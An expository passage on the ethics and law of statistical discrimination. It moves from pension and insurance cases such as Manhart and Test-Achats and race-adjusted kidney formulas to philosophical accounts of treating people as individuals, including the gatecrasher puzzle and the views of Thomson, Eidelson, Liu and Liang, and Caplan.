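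This argument does not apply if Solomon's credence is exactly 1, because no evidence can then lower it. Someone certain that a coin is fair must likewise dismiss 90 heads in 100 tosses as a fluke. Silva doubts that anyone could rationally be so certain about something as hard to judge as intelligence. Solomon may also keep his belief, as Begby suggested, if he meets intelligent women only at his university, but that explanation does not cover the woman on the bus.

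On Silva's figures, a man who thinks the chance is probably 0.9 loses his prejudice faster than one who thinks it is probably 0.6. Meeting one intelligent man and one intelligent woman has a probability of 0.09 on the first view, 0.24 on the second and 0.25 if the chances are equal. The milder prejudice lasts longer because it predicts almost the same experiences as the truth does. With one of Silva's milder priors, the man's confidence in his prejudice falls below one half only after he has met about 150 people.

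The argument works less well for generics that do not compare groups, such as "people from that town steal". Like "ducks lay eggs", this sentence might seem true to someone who knows that most people in the town have never stolen anything. But someone who defends it this way can't also use it to predict that the next applicant from the town is a thief. An employer needs to estimate how likely that is, and a generic that allows any number of exceptions does not provide an estimate.

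The argument also assumes that counterexamples keep arriving. An employer who no longer hires women will not meet any counterexamples at work, and may take the all-male senior staff as further confirmation. Silva compares this to fishing with a net that lets small fish escape and concluding that the lake contains mostly large ones. If promotion has favoured men, a shortage of women at the top is weak evidence of how many could do the job. Solomon can also learn from other people's testimony or from national school results, without meeting everyone himself.

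### Telling mistaken beliefs from accurate ones

An outsider who sees an employer prefer men can't easily tell whether the employer dislikes women, holds accurate beliefs about a real difference or holds mistaken ones. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, found a way to distinguish these explanations by looking at how people treat someone who already has a record. In an experiment on a large website where users evaluate each other's posts, they assigned posts to accounts that differed in the user's apparent gender and past evaluations.

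Users who appeared to be women faced substantial discrimination when they had no earlier evaluations. After a series of good evaluations, the discrimination reversed, and women's posts received better evaluations than men's.

Onuchic explains why accurate beliefs would not produce this reversal in their model. Suppose women's posts really were worse on average and every evaluator knew it. An evaluator would lower the rating of a woman's post to allow for the average, so a woman would need a better post than a man to get the same rating. If a man and a woman have the same ratings, those ratings already include the adjustment, so the next evaluator has no reason to favour either.

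Now suppose that half of the evaluators wrongly think women's posts are worse and take 10 points off, and that the other half are fair-minded and know this. A fair-minded evaluator who sees that a man has an earlier rating of 70 accepts it as accurate. A woman's 70 could be a fair rating or an 80 that a prejudiced evaluator marked down, so the fair-minded evaluator should think more highly of her than of the man. With enough fair-minded evaluators, women with good records will do better than men with the same records. Bohren and colleagues therefore attribute the discrimination on the website to biased beliefs.

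Their model also predicts that initial discrimination based on beliefs shrinks when evaluators can judge a person's work more accurately, while discrimination based on dislike may not. Evidence from a single evaluation is often not enough to distinguish the two, because mistaken beliefs can look just like dislike.

The reversal is strong evidence only if the model fits the case. Roland Fryer showed in 2007 that a reversal can also occur when employers' beliefs are accurate. In Fryer's model, an employer sets a higher hiring standard for one group. The members who meet it are more likely to learn new skills easily, so the employer may favour them for promotion. This explanation seems to fit the website less well, because the researchers assigned the posts and the users behind the accounts did not train for anything. Evaluators could still have believed, however, that a woman with good ratings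 was unusually determined.

The reversal also helps only those who build a record. A woman whose first posts receive poor ratings because of her gender may stop posting, and an applicant no firm hires has no job performance for later employers to reinterpret.

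## Pensions, insurance and medical formulas in court

Courts in the United States and Europe have had to decide whether pension funds and insurers may judge a worker by a statistic about her sex that everyone involved accepts as accurate. An employer can correct a mistaken belief about a group by watching how its members work, but a pension fund can't find out how long a particular worker will live until she dies.

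### Equal pensions, unequal contributions

In the early 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power employed 10,000 men and 2,000 women. It paid the same monthly pension to retired men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Its female employees would on average live a few years longer than the men, so their pensions cost more on average. The Department therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, which left a woman with less take-home pay than a man with the same salary.

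In 1973, five women and their union sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of that individual's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–2 in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the higher contributions were unlawful.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, called it "unquestionably true" that women as a class live longer than men. But many women die younger than the average man. Those women had received smaller paychecks because of their sex, and would get nothing extra in retirement to make up for it. Because Title VII protects individuals, Stevens held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for treating a member of that class worse.

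The Department replied that it had charged for longevity, not sex. Stevens pointed out that its contributions divided workers exactly by sex but only roughly by lifespan. He added that the same argument would have let an employer charge white workers more for their pensions, since a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. Stevens thought that nobody could reasonably read Title VII as allowing that.

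### Do men subsidize women?

The Department's strongest argument concerned fairness to men. If women cost more and pay the same, somebody else has to make up the difference. Suppose all the employees earn equal salaries and a man contributes $100 a month, so that a woman contributes $114.84. To fund the same pensions with equal contributions, everyone would have to pay

(10,000 × $100 + 2,000 × $114.84)/12,000 = $102.47

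Each man would pay about 2.5% more than before and each woman about 11% less. The increase for each man is small because men outnumbered women five to one.

Stevens accepted that there would be some subsidy but denied it was unfair. In any group plan, people with lower risks subsidize people with higher ones. Healthy workers pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers help pay for married workers' pensions. The Department's plan also paid benefits to surviving spouses, so some of what men lost on their own pensions might go to their longer-lived wives. And the Department already charged men and women equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, so by its own standard of fairness it was overcharging women for that benefit.

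Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy labor, but it can't test when she will die. Burger argued that using reliable statistics in that situation treats women "as individually as it is possible to do". Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the majority's result but shared Burger's doubt. The case also worried some actuaries, the statisticians who price pensions and insurance. *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy* (Grubbs, 1978) describes the brief their professional bodies filed.

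Burger was right that the Department could not know when any one woman would die, but it could have known much more about her than her sex. Part of the gap in life expectancy between men and women came from men's heavier smoking. Stevens also cited figures from around 1950 showing that a 20-year-old man could expect to live to 70.9 if married and 60.6 if divorced. The Department ignored that ten-year difference, yet it charged women more because of a smaller difference between the sexes. Burger answered that sex is easy to measure and captures all the causes of the gap at once, including unknown ones. That makes sex convenient to use, but more individual evidence was available.

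Stevens's argument has a weakness too. Some smokers live to ninety, so a higher premium for smokers also rests on a generalization that is false of some individuals. If such exceptions made a statistic unusable, no insurer could set prices by risk. Sex differs from smoking in *Manhart* because Congress included sex among the protected traits in Title VII, and Stevens wrote that fairness between classes was a matter for the legislature.

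The Court also limited its ruling. It refused to order refunds, because administrators could reasonably have thought the old scheme lawful and large awards might endanger pension funds. It added that an employer could give every retiree an equal sum to buy a pension on the open market. Burger found this odd, since private insurers were free to use the same mortality tables and would give a woman a smaller monthly pension for the same sum. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) narrowed this exception in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, which held that an employer may not offer a pension plan that pays women less each month for equal contributions, even if outside insurers run it.

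### Insurance premiums in Europe

The European Union reached a similar result for private insurance, but on narrower grounds. A 2004 directive required that sex make no difference to individuals' premiums or benefits in new contracts. Article 5(2) let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate, published data showed that sex was "a determining factor" in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organization, and two individuals challenged a Belgian law that used this exemption for life insurance.

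The Council of the European Union, which had adopted the directive, defended the exemption. It argued that equal treatment means treating like cases alike, and that men and women with different risks are not alike. In March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive's purpose was equal premiums for men and women, so it already treated their situations as comparable, and an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. The Court declared Article 5(2) invalid from December 21, 2012.

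This reasoning shows that lawmakers who have committed themselves to equal premiums may not exempt insurers indefinitely, not that an accurate statistic can never justify charging women and men differently. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, an official opinion that advised the Court before it ruled, Kokott (2010) conceded that the Council could have left insurance out of the directive altogether.

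Kokott went further and compared sex with skin color. Even if the risk of skin cancer varied with skin color, Kokott thought it would be plainly unacceptable for a health insurer to set premiums by color, and saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination. Lifespan depends heavily on work, diet, drugs, exercise and social conditions, so an insurer who prices by sex uses it as a "substitute criterion" for things that are harder to record. Kokott held that this practical difficulty does not justify pricing by sex. The opinion cites *Manhart* in support.

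British car insurance gave an early indication of the ruling's effect on prices. Uswitch (2013), a price-comparison service, compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the change. After a month, average premiums had risen by 8% for women and fallen by 6% for men, narrowing the gap from 14% to 2%. For women aged 17 and 18, premiums rose by 50%. *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (Canadian Underwriter, 2013) reported a different study, which found a rise of 22.1%, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19. The two estimates for young women differ widely, and other changes in the market were also affecting prices. Newcastle University (2016) called the evidence of the ruling's impact in Britain limited and pointed out that the Court had not told insurers to raise women's premiums instead of lowering men's.

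A rule of equal prices can work less well when customers are free to leave. Suppose 100 men cost an insurer £800 each and 100 women £600 each, so charging everyone £700 covers the total. If half the women cancel because £700 is too expensive, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to £733, and the premium must rise to match. The employees in Los Angeles could escape the pension plan only by leaving their jobs, and the Department had no evidence that anyone did. The law requires drivers to have insurance, but people can go without life insurance. Kokott noted, however, that nobody in the case had argued that equal premiums would seriously endanger insurers' finances.

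Insurers could also look for other predictors. Actuarial Post's *'Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU* quotes the director of AA Insurance, who called the rule "patently unfair" but said it had led insurers to reassess how they used other information about risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if men drive most of the powerful cars, because engine power is a risk factor in its own right. The insurer may not set prices by the driver's height or weight, because that would mostly be a way of guessing the driver's sex.

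### Starr's case against statistical justifications

American courts have rejected accurate statistics in many cases besides *Manhart*. In *Statistical Discrimination*, Starr (2023) argues that these decisions together form a general principle that nobody may justify otherwise illegal discrimination by citing a generalization about a group, even a true one.

*Craig v. Boren* (1976) concerned a state law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. The state had figures suggesting that young men drove drunk far more often than young women. About 2% of the men in the age group had been arrested for it, more than ten times the 0.18% rate for women. The other 98% of the men had no such arrest, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. In 1996, the Court ruled that the Virginia Military Institute must admit women who wanted its harsh training and could do it, even assuming that most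 women would not choose it. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Court held that a defense lawyer had failed his client by presenting an expert who testified that being Black made the client statistically more likely to be violent.

Starr extends the principle to poverty in criminal cases. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), the state cited studies to argue that a man who had lost his job was more likely to commit another crime. The Court refused to let the state imprison him by "lumping him together with other poor persons".

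Starr complains that courts and hospitals still do what these decisions forbid. When someone is killed or injured, courts often estimate lost earnings from tables that separate people by race and sex, so the family of a Black girl can receive much less than the family of a white boy. Prosecutors have persuaded courts to adjust Black and Hispanic defendants' intelligence scores upwards, which can make a defendant eligible for execution when a white defendant with the same score would not be.

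The National Football League used a similar adjustment when it compensated retired players for brain injuries. Doctors often compared a player's test scores with the normal range for his race. Because that range was lower for Black players, a score that counted as impaired for a white player could count as normal for a Black one. The League said the adjustment helped estimate how well each man had functioned before his injury. Two Black players sued in 2020, and the League agreed in 2021 to stop using it. By August 2022, an initial group of 61 players whose claims had failed were due to be paid.

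The League was using a racial average as its prior for each player's earlier ability. It had some evidence about individual players, because it gives everyone entering its draft a cognitive test without adjusting for race. Critics say the test is biased and is little help in predicting who will play well, but a player's own earlier results could still have been a better baseline than the average for his race.

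Some economists reply that accurate group statistics improve predictions, and that better predictions can mean better medicine or policing. Starr thinks three harms outweigh this benefit. Using the statistics can express contempt for a group, it can make existing inequality a justification for further inequality, and it gives people who dislike a group a respectable excuse for discriminating. The third harm is the hardest for defenders of accurate statistics to dismiss, because a court can rarely tell whether an employer believed a statistic or sought one as an excuse.

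Starr's claim that the practices are illegal is a prediction about how courts would rule if someone brought the right case. The NFL players' case ended on procedural grounds without a ruling on discrimination. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Starr cites, calls the federal courts' treatment of statistical discrimination "hesitant and equivocal".

### The race term in kidney formulas

Doctors use the level of creatinine in the blood, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove, to estimate how well a person's kidneys filter blood. A high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. A formula that many American laboratories adopted after 2009 calculated an estimate from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied it by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

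Suppose the formula gave a patient a filtration rate of 18 before adjusting for race. The unit is millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and healthy young adults score around 100. The reported figure was 18 if the patient was white and 20.9 if the patient was Black. American patients can generally start to accumulate time on the waiting list for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the white patient qualified, while a Black patient with the same blood test result had to get worse, falling to 17.3 on the unadjusted scale, before qualifying.

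Defenders of the race term relied on the studies behind the formula. When researchers measured filtration directly, Black participants' kidneys filtered better on average than those of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Leaving race out of the formula would have made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Some doctors attributed the difference to muscle mass, but the formula did not measure muscle, so it gave a slight Black man the same increase as a heavily built one.

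In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a replacement formula. Its members objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that the race multiplier did not account for the variety among Black patients and could delay their care. The new formula uses creatinine, age and sex. Its developers refitted it to data from people of all races instead of just deleting the multiplier.

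In tests against direct measurement, the old formula's estimates were typically 3.7 units too high for Black participants and 0.5 too high for others. The new formula's estimates were typically 3.6 too low for Black participants and 3.9 too high for others. The typical error for Black participants changed direction but stayed about the same size. The gap between the two groups' errors grew, so in this sense the change made the formula less accurate. Adding a second blood measurement, of cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, made the estimates more accurate without using race. Doctors could therefore avoid much of the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment by paying for another test, as Coffman and colleagues' evaluators could by buying another signal.

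Which error is worse depends on the decision. Overestimating kidney function can delay a transplant, while underestimating it can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor. In 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed and credit them with the lost waiting time. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 had received credit, averaging about two years each.

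Starr reports that the federal Bureau of Prisons applied the racial adjustment to Black prisoners with kidney disease who sought early release on medical grounds, and that one prisoner sued over the policy in April 2022. When Starr wrote, no court had questioned such adjustments.

The new formula still adjusts for sex, and few people object. The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use separate creatinine ranges for men and women, because men on average have more muscle. This generalization also has many exceptions. The sex adjustment is easier to defend than the race term because its cause is better understood, but measuring muscle directly, or using a test that does not depend on muscle, would be fairer to a muscular woman.

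### Why race and sex but not age or address?

The table compares some of the main rules in the United States and the European Union.

| Use of a group statistic | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sex in workplace pensions | Unlawful for contributions and benefits | Benefits may differ where actuarial data justify it |
| Sex in private insurance | Unlawful in health insurance, otherwise largely up to the states | Unlawful in new contracts since December 21, 2012 |
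| Race in insurance | Widely regarded as unlawful, though many states have no specific statute | Unlawful |
| Age in insurance | Generally lawful | Not regulated at EU level, according to the Commission's 2011 guidelines |

American law is strict about sex distinctions in workplace pensions and looser about them in insurance that people buy for themselves, while European law is nearly the reverse. The difference comes from which statutes legislators happened to pass, and it does not seem to reflect a moral principle.

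Other traits receive much less protection. American governments may set ages for driving, drinking and retirement benefits if they have any plausible reason. But employers can rarely judge older workers by statistics about age, because Congress passed a separate law against it. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, points out that employers may lawfully reject applicants who smoke, live in a certain neighborhood or are a certain height on the grounds that such people are less productive on average.

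One possible principle, which Kokott applies to race and sex, is that nobody should suffer for a trait they can't control. But people don't choose their height either, and religion has strong legal protection although people can change it. Kokott's treatment of age is more persuasive. Someone who pays a young driver's premium will later pay an older driver's. If everyone passes through each age, charging by age can treat people equally over a whole life, which charging by sex usually can't do.

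Another possible principle is that the law protects groups with a history of oppression. This explains why race and sex matter more than smoking, and it fits Bolinger's point that small mistakes do more harm when they keep affecting the same people. But it does not explain why young men won in *Craig*, or why a ruling that raised young women's car premiums counts as a victory for equality. Nor does it explain why Congress in 1991 banned employers from adjusting test scores by race, a practice that had helped minority applicants. Those results fit better with a rule against classifying people by race or sex, whoever benefits. Starr would prefer a legal test of whether a practice deepens inequality, but accepts that the Supreme Court does not take that approach.

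Even the rule against classification has exceptions for physical differences between the sexes. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that keep transgender girls and women off female school sports teams. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides West Virginia v. B.P.J. ex rel. Jackson*, the Court asked whether the classification was substantially related to the states' aims, and found separate teams reasonable for safety and fair competition. One athlete's lawyers argued that she had no advantage over other girls because she had received treatment before male puberty, according to Senator Capito's office's *West Virginia case at center of Supreme Court ruling on transgender athletes*. Like the women who wanted to attend the Virginia Military Institute, she asked not to be judged by a generalization that did not fit her, but she lost. Starr had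 found that the Court accepted generalizations about sex only for physical differences related to childbearing, so the exception now seems to be wider.

Neighborhood is the hardest criterion to separate from race, since an address in a segregated city can reveal a good deal about a person's race. Both legal systems can restrict a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but an employer may be able to defend it with a good enough reason. An applicant whose address does not track any protected trait cannot challenge the criterion on this ground. Scholes imagines a suburb where three quarters of the residents are better prepared for work than people elsewhere and the rest, from gang families, are much worse prepared. The suburb's average is the same as everyone else's, but a cautious employer may avoid all its residents because hiring one is riskier. Most of them would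 have been better than average employees, and in most places they have no legal way to object.

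## A peddler judged by statistics

A job applicant rejected because of their address usually has no legal complaint, but may have a moral complaint that nobody judged them as an individual. Liu and Liang (2020) examine this complaint in *What it means to respect individuality* through a story in which a street peddler does the judging.

Austin, a 40-year-old white businessman, is waiting for a taxi outside an expensive shopping mall in Shanghai. A peddler asks if he would like to buy a flower for the young Chinese woman standing next to him. Austin has never met her, and asks why the peddler took them for a couple. In one version, the peddler answers that most middle-aged white men are attracted to young Chinese women. In another, he cites ten years of research by his company, which found that a middle-aged white man and a young Chinese woman standing side by side in this district are very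 likely to be a couple. In the last version, the peddler heard Austin say "sweetie" in Chinese, apparently to the woman, but Austin was talking to his adopted daughter through a headset.

The remark about what white men like is a prejudice. Liu and Liang expect Austin to dislike the answer about research too, even if he believes the figures, but to accept the overheard word as a reason. Yet the research and the word are both factual evidence, and both led the peddler to the same false belief. That belief does Austin no obvious harm, so if the research is a bad reason for it, that must be because of how the peddler got from the research to the belief.

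### Is any evidence only about one person?

The natural explanation is that the research is about a group and the overheard word is about Austin. Critics object that Austin's age, his race and where he was standing are facts about him, just as his words are, and that "sweetie" is evidence of a relationship only because of how other people use the word. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom Liu and Liang quote, concludes that what looks like individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes".

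Bayes' rule supports the critics. Suppose the company found that 70% of such pairs are couples, and that a man is twenty times as likely to seem to say "sweetie" to a partner as to a stranger. A peddler with both pieces of evidence would raise the odds that the pair is a couple from 7:3 to 140:3, a credence of 0.98. Both figures come from earlier cases, and which of them is more personal doesn't affect the calculation. Similarly, an infant has to learn from other people what a smile means before it can use one to judge the adult in front of it.

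Several philosophers still think the two kinds of evidence differ, in something other than how probable they make the conclusion.

### The rodeo and the need for a guarantee

The best-known test case is the gatecrasher, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021) quotes it in full. A rodeo has 1,000 people in its seats, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organizers sue one spectator for the admission money. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Cohen thought it would be plainly unjust for the spectator to lose.

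In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann changes the number who paid to 300 and compares two trials. In one, a police officer testifies to seeing a spectator named John climb the fence, which makes it 0.7 probable that he did. In the other, the court has only the head count, which gives the same probability. Courts would find against John in the first trial but not in the second. If the head count were enough, the organizers could also win against everyone else, including the 300 who paid. At $10 a seat, they would collect $13,000 for seats worth $10,000.

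Thomson (1986) argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that individualized evidence has a suitable causal connection with the fact it supports. If John climbed the fence, that would explain why the officer reports seeing him do it. Thomson's own example is a taxi that causes a crash at night in a town where Red Cab runs six of the ten taxis. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would provide individualized evidence. So would news that Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, because the party could help explain the crash.

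Thomson accepts that, without such evidence, a rational person should have a credence of 0.6 that the taxi was Red Cab's, but she objects to making the company pay on that basis. A jury that relies on the share of taxis is right only by luck, whereas a causal connection, if it exists, guarantees the conclusion. Similarly, someone who is 95% confident that a friend's lottery tickets will lose should not tell him "I know you will lose" and encourage him to throw them away. Some critics say that all evidence is statistical. Thomson replies that we may need statistics to decide how far to trust a witness, but we are then still trusting a causal connection.

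On this account, the infant may have a credence of 0.75 that the next B adult will hurt it, but it has no guarantee. If it saw the adult preparing a syringe, it would have evidence of the kind Thomson wants. The account limits serious acts such as accusing or punishing someone, but it gives less guidance about recoiling from a stranger or offering him a flower.

Blome-Tillmann objects with a case in which Hannah is the first to climb the fence. The crowd follows her example, so her act causes the head count that the organizers use against her. The head count then seems to qualify as individualized evidence, but convicting her on it would be no fairer.

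Schauer thinks Cohen's puzzle rests on a mistake about the law. Courts try people for particular acts, and there were 501 unpaid entries. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator made any particular one of them is only 1 in 1,000. But the organizers could name the spectator's own entry as the act, and the chance that he did not pay for it is still 0.501. Schauer concedes that a puzzle remains when we know what was done but not who did it, as in the taxi case.

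### What a person has chosen, and what one could find out

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson bases the duty to treat people as individuals on their autonomy, or capacity to shape their own lives. We respect this capacity by giving reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of the choices a person has made, and by leaving room for the person to choose differently in future. Judging people without such evidence is like judging a work of art while ignoring what the artist did. In one of Eidelson's examples, an employer rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

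This duty requires people to consider some information, but it never requires them to exclude information that is true and relevant. Eidelson had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) that it does not require people to stop generalizing. It can even require attention to race. If racial bias has distorted some of a university's admissions records, an admissions officer who ignores race may misjudge what an applicant has achieved.

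A learner who has met few people may therefore start from a group estimate, but must give weight to what each individual has chosen to do. The peddler with the research may have done nothing wrong, unless he overlooked some sign of Austin's choices. Liu and Liang object that an account based on autonomy cannot explain discrimination against infants, who have not yet shaped their lives. The account also gives no special weight to a medical test, which reveals nothing about what a patient has chosen.

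The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen treats statistical and non-statistical evidence alike. In the definition Scholes quotes, we treat someone as an individual if our treatment is "informed by all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". Liu and Liang reply that nobody should fail this test by missing one trivial fact, so it works better as an ideal that people can approach to varying degrees. The definition also doesn't separate the peddler with the research from the one who overheard the word, since both may have missed something.

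Someone who can find out very little can easily satisfy the definition, so having few observations is not disrespectful in itself. An infant with five memories treats the newcomer as an individual if it uses all five along with whatever it can see. But an employer with records of five hundred workers does not treat an applicant as an individual if it ignores a reference it could easily have read.

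Lippert-Rasmussen also denies that failing to treat someone as an individual is always wrong, and Scholes agrees in the case of insurance. Customers know that an insurer will treat them as averages, and they accept this in return for protection against large losses. Job applicants haven't agreed to this, and Scholes argues that treating them as bundles of risk can be degrading, because work is central to many people's identity and employers have other ways to choose among them.

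### Looking for a mechanism

Liu and Liang's own proposal is that evidence is individualized if we can reasonably believe that the reason why a clue and a conclusion go together applies to the person we are judging. That reason may be a causal process in a patient's body that a medical test detects. It may also be a social meaning, such as that of a uniform or the word "sweetie", which the peddler could reasonably apply to Austin. By contrast, the frequency of couples in a shopping district is a property of the crowd. When the two kinds of evidence give similar support, Liu and Liang prioritize the individualized kind.

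They illustrate this with a disease that affects 90% of the Buddhists in some population. John is a Buddhist, and a 90% reliable test indicates that he does not have the disease. Liu and Liang think we should rely mainly on the test. But if the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, Bayes' rule gives the two pieces of evidence equal weight. The prior odds of 9 to 1 and the likelihood ratio of 1 to 9 cancel out, leaving a credence of 0.5 that John has the disease.

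Liu and Liang reply that many Bayesians use priors that carry little weight when the data are good. Such priors suit a statistician who knows little in advance, but here we know that nine in ten Buddhists have the disease. Starting from even odds would give a credence of 0.1 but would ignore this base rate. A doctor who wants to rely on facts about John can repeat the test. A second negative result, if independent of the first, would lower the credence to 0.1 without ignoring the base rate.

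It is also unclear what counts as a mechanism. Couples tend to stand close together, and the peddler could reasonably believe that this applies to Austin, so part of the company's research seems to be individualized after all. Liu and Liang accept that race would be individualized evidence of income in a society where some mechanism set everyone's pay by race. They deny that we can reasonably believe such a mechanism exists, and add that its existence would not make it just, so evidence can be individualized and still reflect an injustice.

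The proposal makes understanding more important than counting for a learner with few observations. An infant that understood why needles hurt could learn more from seeing one in a stranger's hand than from remembering 200 painful visits by B adults. But learners also have to discover mechanisms and social meanings from examples. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store and expects help from a stranger in an official-looking uniform. The child treats the stranger as interchangeable with any other employee, and may be mistaken, but she does nothing wrong. She could have learned what uniforms mean from only a few people.

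Liu and Liang also offer a measure of whether a judgment shows enough respect. The evidence considered must outweigh the evidence neglected:

sum of (support × cost) > sum of (counter-support × impact ÷ cost)

The left side of the formula covers the evidence the judge considered, and the right side covers the evidence the judge neglected. "Cost" is the cost of obtaining each piece of evidence, and "impact" is how much the belief affects the person. Neglected evidence matters more when its cost is low and the belief has serious effects, which seems right. The left side is less convincing, because considered evidence counts for more when its cost is high. The peddler would get more credit for ten years of research than for a word he overheard at no cost, although Liu and Liang prefer the overheard word.

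### The case for using the statistic

The economist Bryan Caplan defends a more permissive view. In a 2010 post on the economics website Econlib, he discussed what limits ethics should place on statistical discrimination. The reader's comment closest to his own view was "Relying on statistical inference is not unethical; it is simply rational." Caplan thought the most reasonable limit was on what we ask and tell each other about such inferences.

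Caplan pointed out that everyone makes statistical judgments, as when parents prefer female babysitters or people speak Spanish to strangers who look Hispanic. *Differences that make a difference* likewise describes profiling, the use of visible traits to predict hidden ones, as a universal feature of human cognition. Caplan answered the objection that the practice harms people by arguing that any statistical judgment harms those who are better than their group's average, so if that harm made it wrong, nobody could ever judge statistically. He added that employers who treat everyone in a group as average leave its best members for their competitors to hire.

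The argument is even stronger when ignoring the information would hurt someone. Suppose a clinic can screen 100 people for a disease that affects 5% of older patients and 1% of younger ones. Screening only older patients would find five cases on average, while splitting the appointments equally between the groups would find three. Few people would want the clinic to miss two cases for the sake of equal treatment by age. Many also accept higher insurance premiums for young drivers. Anyone who accepts these inferences but rejects similar ones about race or sex needs to explain the difference.

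Gathering individual evidence can cause harm too. Liu and Liang imagine a deadly virus and a vaccine that causes severe discomfort to a small number of people who are naturally immune. A simple test would identify them, but many people would die while doctors waited for results. The doctors may therefore vaccinate everyone, even though they know this will hurt some people without benefiting them.

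Caplan conceded that a norm of "give people a chance" is plausible when the sacrifice is small, and compared it to letting another driver merge in traffic. He also conceded that promises matter. Students expect professors to grade them on their classroom performance alone, even if other information would make predictions more accurate. The reader whose comment he endorsed distinguished an expectation about a person from the way one treats that person. The best response to a low expectation of someone might be to find out more about them. The permissive position is therefore a stronger defence of holding the belief than of acting on it. Caplan's point about competition is also weaker than it looks, because employers who have stopped hiring from a group may never discover its best members.

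### What one accurate guess leaves out

The harm to people who are better than their group's average varies. *The downside of making accurate inferences about people*, a 2015 essay, describes an imaginary technology conference where 90% of the women are recruiters. Anyone who assumes that a woman there is a recruiter will be right nine times in ten, but, as at Basu's club, the mistakes all fall on the same few people. If fifty people meet a female software developer there and all assume she is a recruiter, all fifty will be wrong.

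The essay adds that such mistakes can drive people away. Suppose the women at the conference are 90 recruiters and 10 developers, and half the developers decide not to return. The proportion of recruiters among the women rises from 90% to 90/95, or about 95%, so acting on the assumption has made it more accurate.

Other statistics are accurate because of earlier unfairness. Some employers look for programmers who have published open-source code. The essay argues that this puts women at a disadvantage, partly because people expect them to do more housework and childcare, which leaves them less free time for such projects. Even if published code predicted performance well, a woman with little free time would be harmed by the extra housework and then again when an employer counted the missing code against her.

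An employer did not divide up the housework, but it can still avoid adding to the disadvantage, especially if it could test applicants' programming directly. Liu and Liang similarly give more weight to the individual evidence that racial profiling neglects, because profiling can worsen disadvantages that a group already suffers.

Acting on an expectation can produce the evidence for it. Scholes describes a company in West Africa whose British managers were encouraged to promote African staff but expected them to perform badly. After promoting them, the managers took away some of their new responsibilities, so the staff had no chance to show what they could do. Suppose 80% of the staff would have succeeded with full responsibility, but only 40% without it. Managers who always removed the responsibility would see a success rate of 40%, however many people they promoted, and would think their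 low expectations were correct.

This objection challenges the inference as well as the treatment. The managers' figures would show how people performed with little responsibility, not how they would perform with more. According to Scholes, even Lippert-Rasmussen, who sees little wrong with accurate statistical discrimination, makes an exception for self-fulfilling expectations.

### When fairness should override the inference

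Possible reasons to set aside a sound inference include that better evidence is easy to get, that a mistake would be serious, and that mistakes accumulate. One calculation can cover all three. Let *p* be the credence that a person has some trait. As at the club, *m* is the harm of wrongly treating someone as having it, and *d* is the harm of wrongly treating someone as lacking it. Without further evidence, the expected harm of the better choice is the smaller of (1 − *p*)*m* and *pd*. A question that would settle the matter is worth asking if the burden of asking is smaller than that expected harm.

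At the conference, *p* is 0.9. Suppose you want to avoid recruiters, and you would lose 5 units by talking to one. If you avoided a developer by mistake, you would lose 1 unit and she would lose 9. You could find out what she does by asking her. If you count only your own loss, finding out is worth up to 0.1 × 1, or 0.1 units. If you count hers too, it is worth up to 1 unit. If her loss is twice as bad because so many other people have made the same mistake, it is worth up to 1.9.

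None of these considerations is enough on its own. The lost child in the grocery store could ask to see a name badge, but so little depends on her guess that she has no duty to check. The vaccine case shows that even the risk of a grave mistake may not justify delay. Liu and Liang think the doctors would have a much stronger reason to test first if the vaccine killed people who were naturally immune. The doctors would still have to weigh those deaths against the deaths that waiting would cause.

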